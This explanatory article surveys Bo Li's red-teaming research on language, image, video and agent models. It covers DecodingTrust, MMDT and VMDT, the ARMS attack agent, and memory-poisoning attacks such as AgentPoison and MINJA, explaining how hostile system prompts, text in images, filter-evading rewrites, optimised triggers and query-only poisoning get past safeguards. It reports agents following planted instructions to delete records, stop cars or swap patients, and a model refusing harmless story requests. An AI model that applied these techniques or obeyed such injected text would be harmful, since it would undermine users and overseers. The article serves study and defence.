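# Bo Li's trustworthiness evaluations of multimodal models and AI agents

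## Bo Li's argument about agents and the work behind it

Bo Li is a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and a co-founder of Virtue AI, which developed security software for AI systems. Li's research group evaluates the trustworthiness of AI models, testing them for safety, fairness, privacy, robustness and similar properties rather than usefulness. Much of that work is red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures before someone else does. In 2023 the group and its collaborators published DecodingTrust, a test suite for language models. They have since extended the approach to models that handle images and video, and to agents. An agent is a language model connected to tools, and often to a memory, so that it can take actions over several steps.

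Li's main claim about agents is that securing the model protects only a small part of the system, because an attacker can also target the agent's tools, memory and environment.

Li was attacking machine-learning systems well before agents became common. A university profile, Seidlitz's *Taking the Time to Implement Trust in AI* (2023), describes a project for the US defence research agency DARPA in which a red team presented attacks and a blue team tried to defend against them. Li's students also generated dangerous traffic situations to test self-driving cars.

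### DecodingTrust

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DecodingTrust*, tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in the versions of 1 and 14 March 2023. They kept to those fixed versions so that others could repeat the results. Li was the last-named author. The suite covers eight perspectives:

- Toxicity: whether the model writes abusive text.
- Stereotype bias: whether it agrees with stereotyped statements about demographic groups.
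- Adversarial robustness: whether wording altered by an attacker makes it answer wrongly.
- Out-of-distribution robustness: how it copes with unfamiliar material, such as Shakespearean phrasing or events later than its training data.
- Robustness to adversarial demonstrations: whether misleading worked examples in the prompt throw it off.
- Privacy: whether it leaks personal details from its training data or from earlier in the conversation.
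- Machine ethics: whether it recognises immoral acts as immoral.
- Fairness: whether its predictions treat demographic groups differently.

The toxicity test shows how the suite works. The team took about 1,200 harmless sentence openings from an existing collection and had each model continue every opening 25 times. An automated classifier scored the continuations, and a model failed on an opening if any of the 25 was toxic. Under an ordinary system prompt (the instructions a developer gives a model before the user writes anything), GPT-4 failed on 0.3% of the openings. The team then used a hostile system prompt, which told the model that it need not obey OpenAI's content policy and that rude and toxic language was preferred, and repeated much of this in the user's message. GPT-4's failure rate rose to 100%, and GPT-3.5's rose from 1.2% to 99%.

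One toxic continuation in 25 counts as a failure, so 100% does not mean that everything GPT-4 wrote was toxic. The result shows how completely the model followed hostile instructions once they were in the system prompt. In an ordinary product the developer writes that prompt, and the result does not measure how easily an outsider could insert such instructions, which becomes the central question for agents.

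GPT-4 usually did better than GPT-3.5 on standard tests but worse under adversarial prompts. Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because GPT-4 follows instructions more precisely, including misleading ones. If they are right, the ability that makes a model useful as an agent also makes it more likely to follow instructions planted by an attacker.

Two smaller experiments in the suite introduced methods that the group's later projects rely on. In the first, the team put worked examples in the prompt that linked a meaningless string, "cf", to a wrong answer. Both models then tended to give wrong answers when the string appeared. Such a string is a trigger, a word or phrase that activates planted behaviour when it appears in a request. In the second, the team wrote misleading texts to fool small open models and then tried them on OpenAI's models. Texts developed against one of the small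 models, Alpaca, had an attack success rate of 89.2% against GPT-4 on one classification task. (Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that reach their stated goal, which each study defines in its own way.) Alpaca served as a surrogate, a model used to develop test cases for other models. An attacker can experiment freely on a surrogate, but the resulting test set is biased towards cases that fool it.

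The method is to choose the perspectives, build hard cases for each, and score the outputs. Li's group reused it for image models in MMDT, and then for agents. *DecodingTrust* is now mostly of historical interest because the two models it focused on are long out of date. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of a workshop on trustworthy language processing, counts *DecodingTrust* among the first broad evaluation protocols for proprietary models and describes such frameworks as snapshots in time.

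### What an agent adds

Suppose a user tells an agent to pay the plumber's invoice. The agent framework, or harness, is the software around the model. It sends the model the request and a description of each available tool. The model calls the email tool to search for the invoice, and the framework runs the search and adds the plumber's message to the text the model is working from. The model then queries the agent's retrieval memory, a store of past cases or documents, for the entries most similar to the current request. These might include a record of how the user paid the plumber last year. Finally, the model calls the payment tool with an account number and an amount, and the framework makes the payment.

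An attacker can go after that money in several ways. Anyone can send an email that looks like an invoice and includes an order to use a different account. This is prompt injection, which means changing what a model does by planting instructions in material it reads. An attacker who can reach the memory can plant a false record of last year's payment, which is memory poisoning, and can tie the record to a trigger so that the agent works normally the rest of the time. Li's group tried this in a project called AgentPoison. Whoever publishes a tool can hide instructions in its description, and sometimes the attacker is the user.

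A system's attack surface is all the places where an attacker can feed something into it. A chatbot that only answers its user has a fairly small one. Defenders can add guardrails, which are separate checks that block or flag a model's inputs, outputs or actions. If an agent can make payments, for example, a guardrail might hold any payment to an account the user has never paid before.

Scoring also changes with agents. *DecodingTrust* could judge a model by what it wrote. In the invoice example, the harm is a transfer to the wrong account. A polite, sensible final message to the user doesn't show that the money went to the right one, so the tester has to check the account.

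### The argument in Li's 2025 talk

Li (2025), in *Guarding the Age of Agents*, set out the argument in a short talk that FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, posted on 1 December 2025. (FAR.AI's summary gives Li's affiliation as CMU, presumably Carnegie Mellon University. This looks like a slip: the group's papers list Illinois and, more recently, the University of Chicago.)

Li's argument starts from the premise that "model security is only a small piece of the agent", which also has an environment, tools and memories. Testing the model alone therefore leaves most of the agent's parts untested.

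Li then argues that nobody can assess the risk of agents in general, because agents are tied to applications and the same action can be severe in one domain and fine in another. Sending a file to an outside address is routine for a sales assistant but may be a serious breach in a hospital. The tester therefore starts with a domain, identifies the risk categories and policies that apply there, and then designs attacks. *DecodingTrust*, by contrast, tested every model on the same eight perspectives.

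For both reasons, Li turns to simulation. Testers need web pages and files they can safely poison or doctor to see how an agent responds. In the talk, Li announced a sandbox of simulated websites and operating systems where anyone can place an agent and a second, automated agent attacks it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) published the system the following May in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*.

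The last step in Li's argument is protecting agents. Li would like to fix the model itself, through alignment training and better logical reasoning, but considers this very hard. In the meantime, Li wants something like a firewall that plugs into any agent and checks it at the prompt, action, tool call and network levels. Li ended the talk by demonstrating a stock-trading agent carrying an injected instruction to buy Meta shares whatever it observed, then connecting it to a security agent that drew on the group's ShieldAgent work. The security agent flagged the risky action, named the policy it broke and suggested a next step. Li called this a prototype. One staged attack is little evidence of how many attacks such a layer would miss or how many legitimate trades it would delay.

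Li also said in the talk that the automated attacker had about 15 red-teaming algorithms to choose from, and that adding more did not improve the attack success rate much. Li's explanation was that a diverse set of algorithms already covers most of the space of possible attacks. The team was still trying to work out under what conditions it could prove such coverage.

That result would be valuable because testers would know when to stop. But Li gave no figures, and a plateau can have other causes. The added algorithms may have resembled the old ones, or the remaining goals may have been impossible to achieve in that sandbox. Either would flatten the curve while leaving unfamiliar kinds of attack untested. Chen and colleagues report that the published platform's library has more than 200 attack strategies, though a strategy may be a smaller unit than what Li meant by an algorithm.

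The weakest part of the talk is its opening example. Li said that prompt injections and jailbreaks had caused autonomous trading bots to make bad purchases, and that one real case wiped out $130 billion within seconds, but gave no date or source. The story closely resembles an April 2013 event, when hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House, and US stocks briefly lost roughly that much value. If Li meant that event, the example predates language-model agents by years. It is a reasonable analogy, since automated traders probably acted on text that an attacker had planted, but it isn't evidence of financial losses from prompt injection.

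### When a new component adds risk

A longer list of components does not by itself show that an agent is more dangerous. A tool or a memory gives an attacker a new opening only if the attacker can write to it and the agent acts on what it finds there. A memory that only the user can fill, and that never holds outside content, adds little for an outsider to exploit. A payment tool that refuses unknown accounts may even make the whole system safer. Calling the model a "small piece" also does not show what share of successful attacks a better model would prevent.

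That share could be large. In the invoice example, the attacker's order arrives by email, but the money moves only because the model treats text from a stranger as an instruction. One could call this a failure of either the environment or the model. A model that reliably distinguished genuine instructions from strangers' text would block many of these attacks. Li's case for outside layers therefore depends heavily on the judgement that nobody will build such a model soon.

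Experiments by Li's own collaborators give some support to the second half of the objection. Chen and colleagues report that attacks succeeded less often in finance-related settings such as PayPal, where agents frequently ignored even obvious injections in tool descriptions.

The first half is harder to rely on in practice, because people can gain write access indirectly. If an agent saves a summary of each email to its memory, anyone who can send it an email can write to that memory, even if the designer didn't intend this. Someone who audits only the memory would miss the problem.

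Li had already described the rigour needed to answer this objection. In 2023, Li told Seidlitz that nobody can call a system trustworthy against any arbitrary attack, so researchers have to characterise their threat model precisely. For an agent, that means stating what the attacker can write to, what the attacker knows about the system and what counts as success. Specifying these three things turns "the agent has a larger attack surface" from a near-truism into a claim that an experiment can test.

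### Virtue AI

Li has had a commercial stake in the argument. A company that sells protection for agents benefits when customers believe that the model developer's own safeguards are not enough, and high attack success rates help persuade them. Six of the 2026 platform paper's 17 authors list Virtue AI as an affiliation, and the paper gives a Virtue AI address for Li. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at who chose the attacks and who judged the outcomes. The team has released the platform as open source, so others can check the findings. Li also has philanthropic funding for similar work. Schmidt Sciences' *Bo Li* describes a grant to build a virtual environment for red-teaming AI systems and agents.

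In June 2026, Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* reported that Meta was hiring Li and the co-founders Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, along with other members of the team. On 17 August, the network-security company Fortinet announced that it "has acquired" Virtue AI, according to the text reproduced in Pipeline's *Fortinet Acquires Virtue AI for Continuous AI Protection*. Kerravala (2026), in *Fortinet's Virtue AI acquisition rebalances the agentic AI security equation*, instead described the deal as an intent to acquire. Fortinet did not disclose the price, which it called immaterial to its business. In the announcement, Fortinet advertises agent testing across more than 50 sandboxed environments and 14 high-stakes domains, the same counts that Chen and colleagues give for the research platform.

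The sale appears to have closed. Cooley (2026), the law firm that advised Virtue AI, lists the acquisition among its work, and in November Fortinet (2026) launched a service for inspecting AI traffic that uses Virtue AI's technology. The arrangement with Meta did not last. On 2 October, Gold (2026) reported in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* that Meta said it was letting go of employees it had hired from the company because of clashing work styles.

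## Fixed test sets for image and video models

Li's group worked with Dawn Song's group at Berkeley to extend the *DecodingTrust* method to images in *MMDT* (Multimodal DecodingTrust). Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a fixed set of prompts and pictures to eight text-to-image models, which make an image from a written prompt, and ten image-to-text models, which take an image, usually with a question, and answer in text. Six of the eight lead authors worked at Illinois or Chicago and two at Berkeley, and Li and Song are listed last.

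MMDT covers six perspectives. The sizes below give the text-to-image items first.

| Perspective | Test | Size | One result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Ask for harmful images or text, openly or in disguise | 1,080 and 1,170 | OpenAI's GPT-4V gave harmful answers to 1.4% of requests, the open model LLaVa to 62.1% |
| Hallucination | Ask for scenes with particular objects, numbers and positions, or ask about such details in a picture | 2,900 and 2,900 | The best average accuracy was 46.9%, by Amazon's Nova Pro |
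| Fairness | Ask for pictures or stories about people and see which groups get which roles | 1,776 and 12,232 | Meta's Llama-3.2 looked the fairest image-to-text model, mostly because it refused to answer |
| Privacy | Compare outputs with training images, or ask where a photo was taken and who is in it | 994, and 1,816 street views plus smaller sets | OpenAI's GPT-4o named the right country for 98.16% of street views containing text, and the right ZIP code for 27.13% |
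| Adversarial robustness | Reuse prompts and images that fooled other models | 2,848 and 1,948 | Accuracy of OpenAI's DALL·E 3 fell from 80.8% to 61.4% |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Rewrite prompts in Shakespearean or unusual English; blur photos or restyle them as paintings | 800 and 960 | The average score of SDXL, an open image model, fell from 54.1 to 29.1 on Shakespearean prompts |

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are a record of that period and no guide to current products.

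MMDT is the first unified platform of its kind, as Xu and colleagues call it, only in the narrow sense that it tests text-to-image and image-to-text models in the same suite. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) had published *MultiTrust*, a broad benchmark for image-to-text models, nine months earlier. By Xu and colleagues' own comparison, it already covered all six perspectives for those models. *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) later introduced MultiTrust-X, a benchmark that also compares ways of fixing trustworthiness problems.

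### One request, from prompt to score

Gambling is one of the risk categories in the text-to-image safety test. The team had GPT-4 write ten blunt requests for each category and checked them by hand. A blunt gambling request might ask for a poster urging people to bet their savings. GPT-4 then rewrote each request to look innocent, so the poster might become a detail in a scene from a novel. For a third version, an algorithm searched for wording that would get past the safety filter of DALL·E 2, an older OpenAI model. About 60% of the blunt requests already got past it, and the team left those unchanged.

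The tester sends a request to the model. An error message or a black image means that the filter blocked the request. The bypass rate is the share of requests that get past the filter. If the model returns an image, the tester uses GPT-4o to check whether it contains direct and explicit harmful content in the request's category. The harmful content generation rate is the share of all requests, including blocked ones, that produce an image with such content, so it can't be higher than the bypass rate.

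(The introduction of *MMDT* gives 30 risk categories for text-to-image models and 11 for image-to-text models, while the appendix lists 36 and 13. The appendix is right. Ten requests in each of 36 categories, in three versions, make 1,080, and 30 requests in each of 13 categories, in three versions, make 1,170.)

Disguising the requests raised DALL·E 3's bypass rate from 0.503 to 0.947, but its harmful content generation rate fell from 0.122 to 0.106. Of the 360 blunt requests, 181 got through and 44 produced a harmful image. Of the disguised requests, 341 got through and 38 produced a harmful image. Among requests that got through, the share that produced a harmful image fell from about one in four to one in nine.

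A tester who looked only at refusals would have concluded that the disguise nearly doubled the danger. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model may draw something harmless because it fails to follow a complicated request. In *VMDT*, Potter, Wang and colleagues (2025) saw the same drop in most of the video models they tested and attributed it to limited capability, not better safety. If they are right, the same disguises could produce more harm with a model that follows instructions better.

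The drop also depends on how strict the filter is. Amazon's Nova Canvas blocked most blunt requests, and disguising them raised its bypass rate from 0.158 to 0.678 and its harmful content generation rate from 0.092 to 0.153. A disguise can only help an attacker if the filter would have stopped the plain request, and for a model with no filter it just makes the picture harder to draw. Xu and colleagues write that harmful output fell for every text-to-image model under both the innocent-looking and the filter-evading prompts, but their results table shows that it rose for six of the eight models with the filter-evading prompts.

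### Requests written inside a picture

The image-to-text safety test is more directly relevant to Li's argument about attack surfaces. In one version, the team wrote a harmful request on a blank image and typed only an instruction to follow the text in the image. In another, they typed the request and attached an image optimised to weaken a model's safeguards.

Nova Pro gave harmful answers to 59.5% of requests written in an image but only 6.2% of typed requests, even when the hostile image was attached to the typed ones. For InternVL2, an open model, the figures were 73.6% and 15.6%. Safeguards that worked on typed text apparently did not carry over to text in an image, so adding image input gave attackers a new way to get harmful answers.

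The team did not test the same requests typed with no picture at all, so the comparison isn't clean. The gap is still large enough to be decent evidence that a new input channel can bring a new weakness. It does not show that the weakness has to be fixed outside the model, because OpenAI had largely closed the gap and Amazon had not. GPT-4V gave no harmful answers in either version, and GPT-4o gave them to 8.7% of the requests in pictures and 6.9% of the typed ones.

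### When refusing looks like fairness

In one of the fairness tests, an image-to-text model is given a photo of two people and a prompt to write a short story about two characters, such as a doctor and a nurse. A second model reads the story and records which person got which role. The group unfairness score is the difference between the groups' shares of a role. If a man is the doctor in 70 stories out of 100 and a woman in 30, the score is 0.4, and an even split gives zero. A model that refuses every time also scores zero, because no one is assigned a role.

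Llama-3.2 had the lowest group unfairness score for social stereotypes of the ten image-to-text models, at 0.033, and it refused 85% of the items in this part of the test. It refused one request for a story about a doctor and a nurse on the grounds that it could not write sexually explicit content.

A separate test measured what Xu and colleagues call overkill fairness, which means giving up historical accuracy in pursuit of diversity. They showed each model two portraits of a historical group, such as the fathers of classical music, and asked which was more accurate. The score is the share of wrong answers, and a refusal counts as wrong. Llama-3.2 refused 99% of these items and scored 0.995, where 1 is the worst possible score. Its results on the two tests mostly reflect its refusals to answer, not extreme fairness or extreme carelessness about history.

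The overkill score is hard to interpret for other models too. The model chooses between two portraits, so guessing gives 0.5, and six of the ten models scored between 0.45 and 0.56. Xu and colleagues see a trade-off because GPT-4o, GPT-4V and Google's Gemini Pro-1.5 did worst on group fairness and best on historical accuracy. A simpler explanation is that those three could do the portrait task and most of the others could not.

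### Items chosen because other models failed them

The poor hallucination scores depend heavily on how the team picked the questions. For one scenario, the team wrote 2,000 questions of each type about ordinary photographs, such as what an object is or how many chairs there are. They tested three open models as surrogates and kept the 100 hardest questions of each type. The surrogates averaged between 44% and 51% on the full set, but all three scored zero on the questions the team kept.

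GPT-4o scored 25.3% on those questions, and only 14% on the object questions among them. The weaker surrogate models had correctly answered 76% to 79% of the full set of object questions, so GPT-4o almost certainly names more than 14% of the objects in everyday photos correctly. Nobody can calculate its usual error rate without its score on all 2,000 questions.

Selecting hard items is a sensible way to keep a test from being too easy, and it can still show which kinds of question models tend to get wrong. But it creates two further problems.

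Selecting items that the surrogate models fail favours faulty items, because every surrogate will fail a question with a wrong answer key. Xu and colleagues had people check the hallucination items and their labels, which should have caught many of these faults. The test of unfamiliar inputs shows how such faults can arise. For that test, the team kept prompts that the surrogates handled in plain English but failed after rewriting. One of the examples that guided the rewriting began as a request for an airplane to the right of a cat, but the Shakespearean version puts the cat to the right of the airplane. A model that drew this version faithfully would fail a check based on the original request, and the selection would tend to keep the item as a hard one.

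The selection also penalises models that resemble the surrogates. One surrogate was a version of LLaVa, and the LLaVa model under test did worst on the ordinary-photo questions. The effect is clearer with the adversarial images. LLaVa's accuracy was 38.3% on images the team built to fool the LLaVa surrogate, but 85.0% and 92.9% on images built to fool the other two. Of the eight models with a before-and-after comparison, the seven other than LLaVa lost less than three percentage points or gained slightly, although Xu and colleagues conclude that image-to-text models are vulnerable to adversarial images. The attacks hurt text-to-image models much more, cutting their average accuracy by roughly 15 to 19 points.

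Nova Pro's first place for hallucination is also fragile, because its lead over GPT-4o comes from one scenario. Averaged over the other five, GPT-4o scores 44.9% and Nova Pro 42.1%. The questions in the deciding scenario contain false claims about a picture, and a response counts as correct if it includes a negative word such as "no" or "not". The team checked this rule against human judgement on 100 answers and found 93% agreement, but a model that often contradicts its users will still benefit from it. Amazon and Virtue AI were among the project's funders.

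The location test is more informative about real risk, because the team did not use surrogates to choose the street views. They excluded landmarks and used only images taken after 2023, to make it less likely that a model had memorised them. GPT-4o's 98.16% for the country and 27.13% for the ZIP code apply to the 435 images that contained text, such as street signs. On the 1,381 without text, it got 93.56% and 15.50%. That works out at about 95% and 18% for the whole collection. Even the lower ZIP code figure is a serious privacy concern, since a stalker could try many photos of the same person's neighbourhood. Models almost never refused the task. (The figures for Llama-3.2 are identical with and without text, to two decimal places, which is probably a copying error.)

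### Video

VMDT extends MMDT's approach to video. Researchers at Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz led the project, with Song as the last-named author and Li as a co-author. Potter and colleagues tested seven models that generate video and 19 that answer questions about it, on the same perspectives as MMDT except unfamiliar inputs. The safety test had 780 items for the video generators and 990 for the question-answering models. The fairness test was the largest, with 1,086 items for the generators and 5,008 for the question-answering models.

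The four open video generators refused none of the harmful requests, and their average harmful content generation rates ranged from 0.24 to 0.36. Closed models were not reliably safer. Amazon's Nova Reel had the lowest rate of any generator, 0.10, but Pika had the highest, 0.40. Nova Reel was also the only generator that produced more harmful output when the team disguised the requests, which fits the pattern in Nova Canvas.

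Potter and colleagues compared the 19 video-to-text models by size to test whether larger models are more trustworthy. Larger models hallucinated less and were more robust to adversarial inputs, but they also showed more demographic bias and were better at working out where a driving video was filmed. Safety was unrelated to size. These results suggest that developers can't rely on scale to fix all of these problems.

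Potter and colleagues added risks that exist only in video, such as flashing that could trigger an epileptic seizure. GPT-4o judged each generated video from ten still frames and agreed with human annotators 86% of the time overall. It probably could not detect rapid flashing that way, so the scores for that risk deserve less trust than the rest.

### An agent that searches for attacks

Fixed test sets become outdated quickly because developers can train against them and attackers switch to new methods. *ARMS* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), first released in October 2025, replaced the fixed list with an agent that looks for attacks on image-to-text models. Zhaorun Chen at Chicago and Xun Liu at Illinois led the work, and Li was the last author.

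A tester gives the agent a harmful request, or just a risk definition from a regulation. The agent picks from 17 attack strategies, 11 of them new, and can combine several. It sends the resulting image and text to the target model. A judge model scores the response for harm, and the agent revises the attack until it succeeds or reaches the turn limit.

The agent also keeps a memory of its most effective attacks, sorted by type of risk and strategy. At first it often explores without using this memory, but it relies on the memory more as it fills up. This is meant to stop the agent from repeating one trick that works. By the team's measure, its attacks were about 96% more diverse than those of X-Teaming, the best earlier system they compared it with.

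The agent's attack success rate was up to 52.1 percentage points higher than X-Teaming's, averaged over six evaluations. The abstract gives this as a 52.1% improvement over existing baselines, which is a different claim. X-Teaming was a text-only system, so part of the gap probably comes from using images rather than from better searching. The agent's rate exceeded 90% in three evaluations against Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, which had a reputation for being hard to break.

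That is strong evidence that a persistent attacker with these tools could usually get harmful output from the model. The agent could keep revising an attack until it succeeded, so the 90% figure isn't the success rate of individual attempts. The search also uses the judge's scores as feedback, so it may sometimes settle on responses that the judge wrongly rates as very harmful.

An adaptive search also makes models harder to compare, because each model faces different attacks. Chen and colleagues therefore saved about 30,000 attacks across 51 risk categories and set aside 1,020 of them as a standard test, favouring ones that worked on several models. They report that training on the larger collection made models harder to attack without making them much less useful. The standard test is fixed, so it will become outdated like other fixed test sets.

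## Controlled attacks on an agent's memory and inputs

Li's group presented an attack on agents that learn from stored examples at NeurIPS in December 2024. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang et al., 2024) is designed to make an agent behave normally until a request contains a chosen trigger, and then take a harmful action chosen by the attacker. The attack is directly relevant to Li's claim that an agent's memory is a target in its own right, because it only adds entries to the memory and does not retrain the model.

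The attacker must be able to add a few entries to the agent's memory. Chen and colleagues argue that this is realistic when an outside company hosts the memory or when the agent draws on pages that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. The attacker also needs access to the embedder, the program that the agent uses to compare requests. The team found that triggers developed on one embedder often worked on others, so an attacker could use a public embedder as a substitute. Finally, the trigger has to appear in a request. The team put it there themselves in the experiments, but a real attacker would have to be the user or find a way to get an odd phrase into someone else's request, which is probably the hardest of the three conditions to meet.

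### Why the agent retrieves the poisoned entries

An embedder turns each request into a long list of numbers. One can think of the list as a point in space, with similar requests close together. When a new request arrives, the agent finds the stored requests nearest to it and shows the model how it handled them. (These agents compare the angles between points, but plain distance gives the same results in the example below.)

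Suppose the space has two dimensions, the memory holds genuine entries at (5, 0), (5, 1) and (5, 2), and the agent fetches the two nearest entries. An ordinary request lands at (4, 0), so the agent fetches (5, 0) and (5, 1). An attacker then adds poisoned entries at (0, 5) and (1, 5). Both are more than five units from the ordinary request, so the agent still fetches the same genuine entries.

Adding the trigger moves the request to (1, 4). The two poisoned entries are 1 and 1.4 units away, and the closest genuine entry is about 4.5 units away, so the agent fetches only poisoned entries. A different request with the same trigger lands at (2, 5) and also retrieves both. The poisoned entries are in the same corner because each is stored under a request that contains the trigger.

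A weaker trigger might move the request only to (4, 3), where the agent would still fetch genuine entries. If triggered requests moved far away but scattered in all directions, the attacker would need poisoned entries in many places. If they formed a tight cluster close to the genuine entries, ordinary requests would sometimes retrieve poisoned entries, and the agent's owner might notice a problem.

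The search for a trigger therefore uses four measures:

- Uniqueness: the average distance from triggered requests to the centres of the clusters of genuine entries. In the example the centre is (5, 1), and both triggered requests are 5 units from it. The attacker wants this to be large.
- Compactness: the average distance from triggered requests to their own midpoint, about 0.7 in the example. The attacker wants this to be small.
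- Target action: the probability that the model chooses the attacker's action when it sees the triggered request and the retrieved entries.
- Coherence: how natural the request reads with the trigger in it, according to a small language model, GPT-2.

The search minimises −U + λC, where U is the uniqueness distance, C is the compactness distance, and λ is the weight on compactness. The other two measures are constraints, each with its own threshold. Few early candidates meet the target-action threshold, so the search also keeps candidates that improve on the previous round.

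The team tested the four parts by removing one at a time. Removing uniqueness cut retrieval success on a question-answering agent from 65.5% to 25.5%, and removing compactness cut it to 38.6%. Both results fit the geometric explanation well. The target-action part has weaker support, because removing it from the attack on a health-record agent raised end-to-end success from 58.3% to 83.6%.

### Results on three agents

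The driving agent plans a car's path, and the attacker wants the car to stop suddenly. The question-answering agent looks up Wikipedia passages to answer common-sense questions, and the attacker wants a wrong or unhelpful answer. The health-record agent writes code to query patient data, and the attacker wants it to delete data. The team ran each agent with two models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, and two kinds of embedder. Each agent's row below is an average over those four set-ups, calculated from the published results.

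| Agent | Genuine entries | Poisoned entries | Retrieval success | Target action once retrieved | End-to-end success | Normal accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 23,000 | 20 | 81.2% | 80.3% | 57.5% | 87.7%, 87.4% |
| Question answering | 10,000 | 4 | 63.8% | 43.1% | 68.5% | 56.2%, 54.5% |
| Health records | about 700 | 2 | 98.4% | 54.7% | 61.6% | 53.8%, 55.8% |
| Average reported by the team | | | 81.2% | 59.4% | 62.6% | 0.74-point loss |

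Retrieval success means every entry the agent fetched was poisoned. The target-action rate is measured only in those cases. End-to-end success is the share of all triggered requests that led to the final harm, so it is not a fraction of the 59.4%.

The team compared AgentPoison with four earlier methods. GCG and AutoDAN search for text that gets past a model's safeguards, CPA poisons document collections used by search systems, and BadChain, which Li co-wrote, plants misleading worked examples. CPA came closest, averaging 58.1% for retrieval and 48.7% end to end. AgentPoison led it by about 23 percentage points on retrieval and 14 end to end.

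The reported 0.74-point average loss in normal performance is correct only if set-ups that improved are counted as zero. With the improvements included, the average loss is 0.03 points, so the attack was even less noticeable than the team reported. However, the question-answering agent lost 4 points in one set-up.

### Checking the headline claims

The abstract of *AgentPoison* reports an average attack success rate of at least 80% "on each agent", with less than 0.1% of the memory poisoned. The 80% figure matches the rate at which agents retrieved poisoned entries, though the question-answering agent's rate was well below that. End-to-end success, in which the attack causes harm, did not exceed 72.5% in any set-up. The share of memory poisoned was about 0.09% for the driving agent and 0.04% for the question-answering agent, but 0.29% for the health-records agent (two entries among 700).

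A more serious problem is that the team counted any wrong or unhelpful answer as a success, whatever caused it. According to the appendix, this is how end-to-end success can exceed retrieval success, as it did in three of the four question-answering set-ups. Without an attack, this agent was wrong 43.8% of the time on average, so the attack may account for only about 25 points of its 68.5% success rate. In one test, BadChain achieved full retrieval on 1.2% of questions and never produced the target action in those cases, yet its end-to-end success rate was 45.1%. The same agent got 49% of questions wrong without an attack.

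Ordinary errors can't explain the health-record results so easily, because success there means issuing a delete command. But in one set-up with Llama 3, 68.9% of requests ended in deletion even though the model wrote the target reasoning in only 7.7% of the cases where retrieval succeeded. If deletion depended on that reasoning, the deletion rate could not have been higher than about 11%. The model probably copied the command from the poisoned examples without writing out the reasoning first. If so, the measure of target reasoning left out many successful attacks.

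For the driving agent, Chen and colleagues mention a collision as an example of the final harm, but they scored whether the planned path strayed too far from a reference path over three seconds. Such a deviation is a reasonable warning sign. The 57.5% is the rate of these deviations, not of crashes, and some of them may be ordinary planning errors.

If every fetched entry has to be poisoned for a retrieval to count as successful, an agent with two poisoned entries in its memory can have fetched at most two entries in a successful retrieval. The team also reports 62% retrieval success with a single poisoned entry, which would mean the agent fetched only one entry at a time. Either the agents relied on very few examples, which makes them easier to take over, or the team scored some tests less strictly than the appendix describes.

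### Two defences

The team tried two defences, a perplexity filter and rephrasing. The filter rejects requests to which a language model assigns unusually low probability. Rephrasing uses a model to reword each request, which may remove the trigger.

Chen and colleagues describe AgentPoison as resilient to both the filter and rephrasing. On the driving agent, end-to-end attack success was 47.2% with the filter and 50.0% with rephrasing, compared with 56.8% for the corresponding GPT-3.5 set-up without a defence. Neither defence lowered the figure for the question-answering agent. On the health-record agent, however, rephrasing cut end-to-end success from 58.3% to 17.0% without reducing normal accuracy. That result appears only in the appendix, as the main text's table of defences omits the health-record agent. The filter was much less attractive than rephrasing because it lowered the driving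 agent's normal accuracy from 91.1% to 74.0%.

A filter might also inspect the memory itself, but the driving attack would be hard to catch this way. The team took real examples in which the car had good reason to stop and added only the trigger, so someone checking the driving advice would find nothing wrong.

### Poisoning a memory without write access

One objection to AgentPoison is that attackers can rarely write to an agent's memory. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* with MINJA, an attack that only requires sending requests and reading the replies. Zhen Xiang, a co-author of *AgentPoison*, also worked on MINJA, but Bo Li did not.

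Suppose an attacker wants a hospital's agent to confuse patient A with patient B. The attacker asks a normal question about A and adds a false explanation of why the agent should look up B's records. The agent follows the explanation and stores the exchange. The attacker then repeats the question with a shorter explanation, and the agent makes the same substitution, now with the earlier exchange as an example. After several rounds, the memory holds a plain question about A followed by reasoning that leads to B's records. When another user asks about A, the agent may retrieve that example and follow it.

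Dong and colleagues tested a shopping agent, a question-answering agent and the health-record agent that AgentPoison had targeted. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's requests planted the false reasoning, and the agents reproduced it in response to 76.8% of later requests about the victim. The second figure ranged from 57.0% for swapping patients to 98.9% for swapping products in one version of the shopping agent. A request counted as a success only if the specific false reasoning appeared, so ordinary mistakes are unlikely to inflate these figures as they did in AgentPoison's question-answering test.

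The conditions favoured the attacker. In the main tests with the shopping and health-record agents, each attack mixed 15 malicious questions with 50 ordinary ones that did not mention the victim. A real patient would often have genuine entries in the memory, which would compete with the false ones. Even unrelated entries sometimes weakened the attack. On one hospital dataset, raising the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100 cut the attack success rate from 68.9% to 31.1%, but the rate stayed above 80% on a second hospital dataset and with the shopping agent.

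MINJA also works only if all users share one memory. Dong and colleagues call this common and give ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting as an example. The example looks like a mistake, because the setting controls whether OpenAI may train on a user's conversations and does not put one user's memories into another user's chats. Giving each user a separate memory would stop the basic attack. The team replies that an attacker could hijack the victim's account, but someone who has done that can already cause plenty of harm without poisoning the memory.

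The team also asked GPT-4o to flag malicious requests. With a prompt written for this attack, it caught 131 of 135 on one hospital dataset but none on the shopping agent. With a general prompt, it caught 123 of 135 on the same hospital data but also flagged 34 of 50 innocent requests.

### An attacker who never talks to the agent

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, removed the need for a shared memory. In this study, published at an ICML 2026 workshop, the attacker cannot use the agent at all and only plants text in web pages, emails or files that it might read. The team identified four ways for such text to end up in memory:

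- The text tells the agent to remember something, and it obeys.
- The agent has standing instructions to save useful information, and the text looks useful.
- The agent summarises a long session to save space, and the text survives into the summary.
- The agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure that includes a step the attacker suggested.

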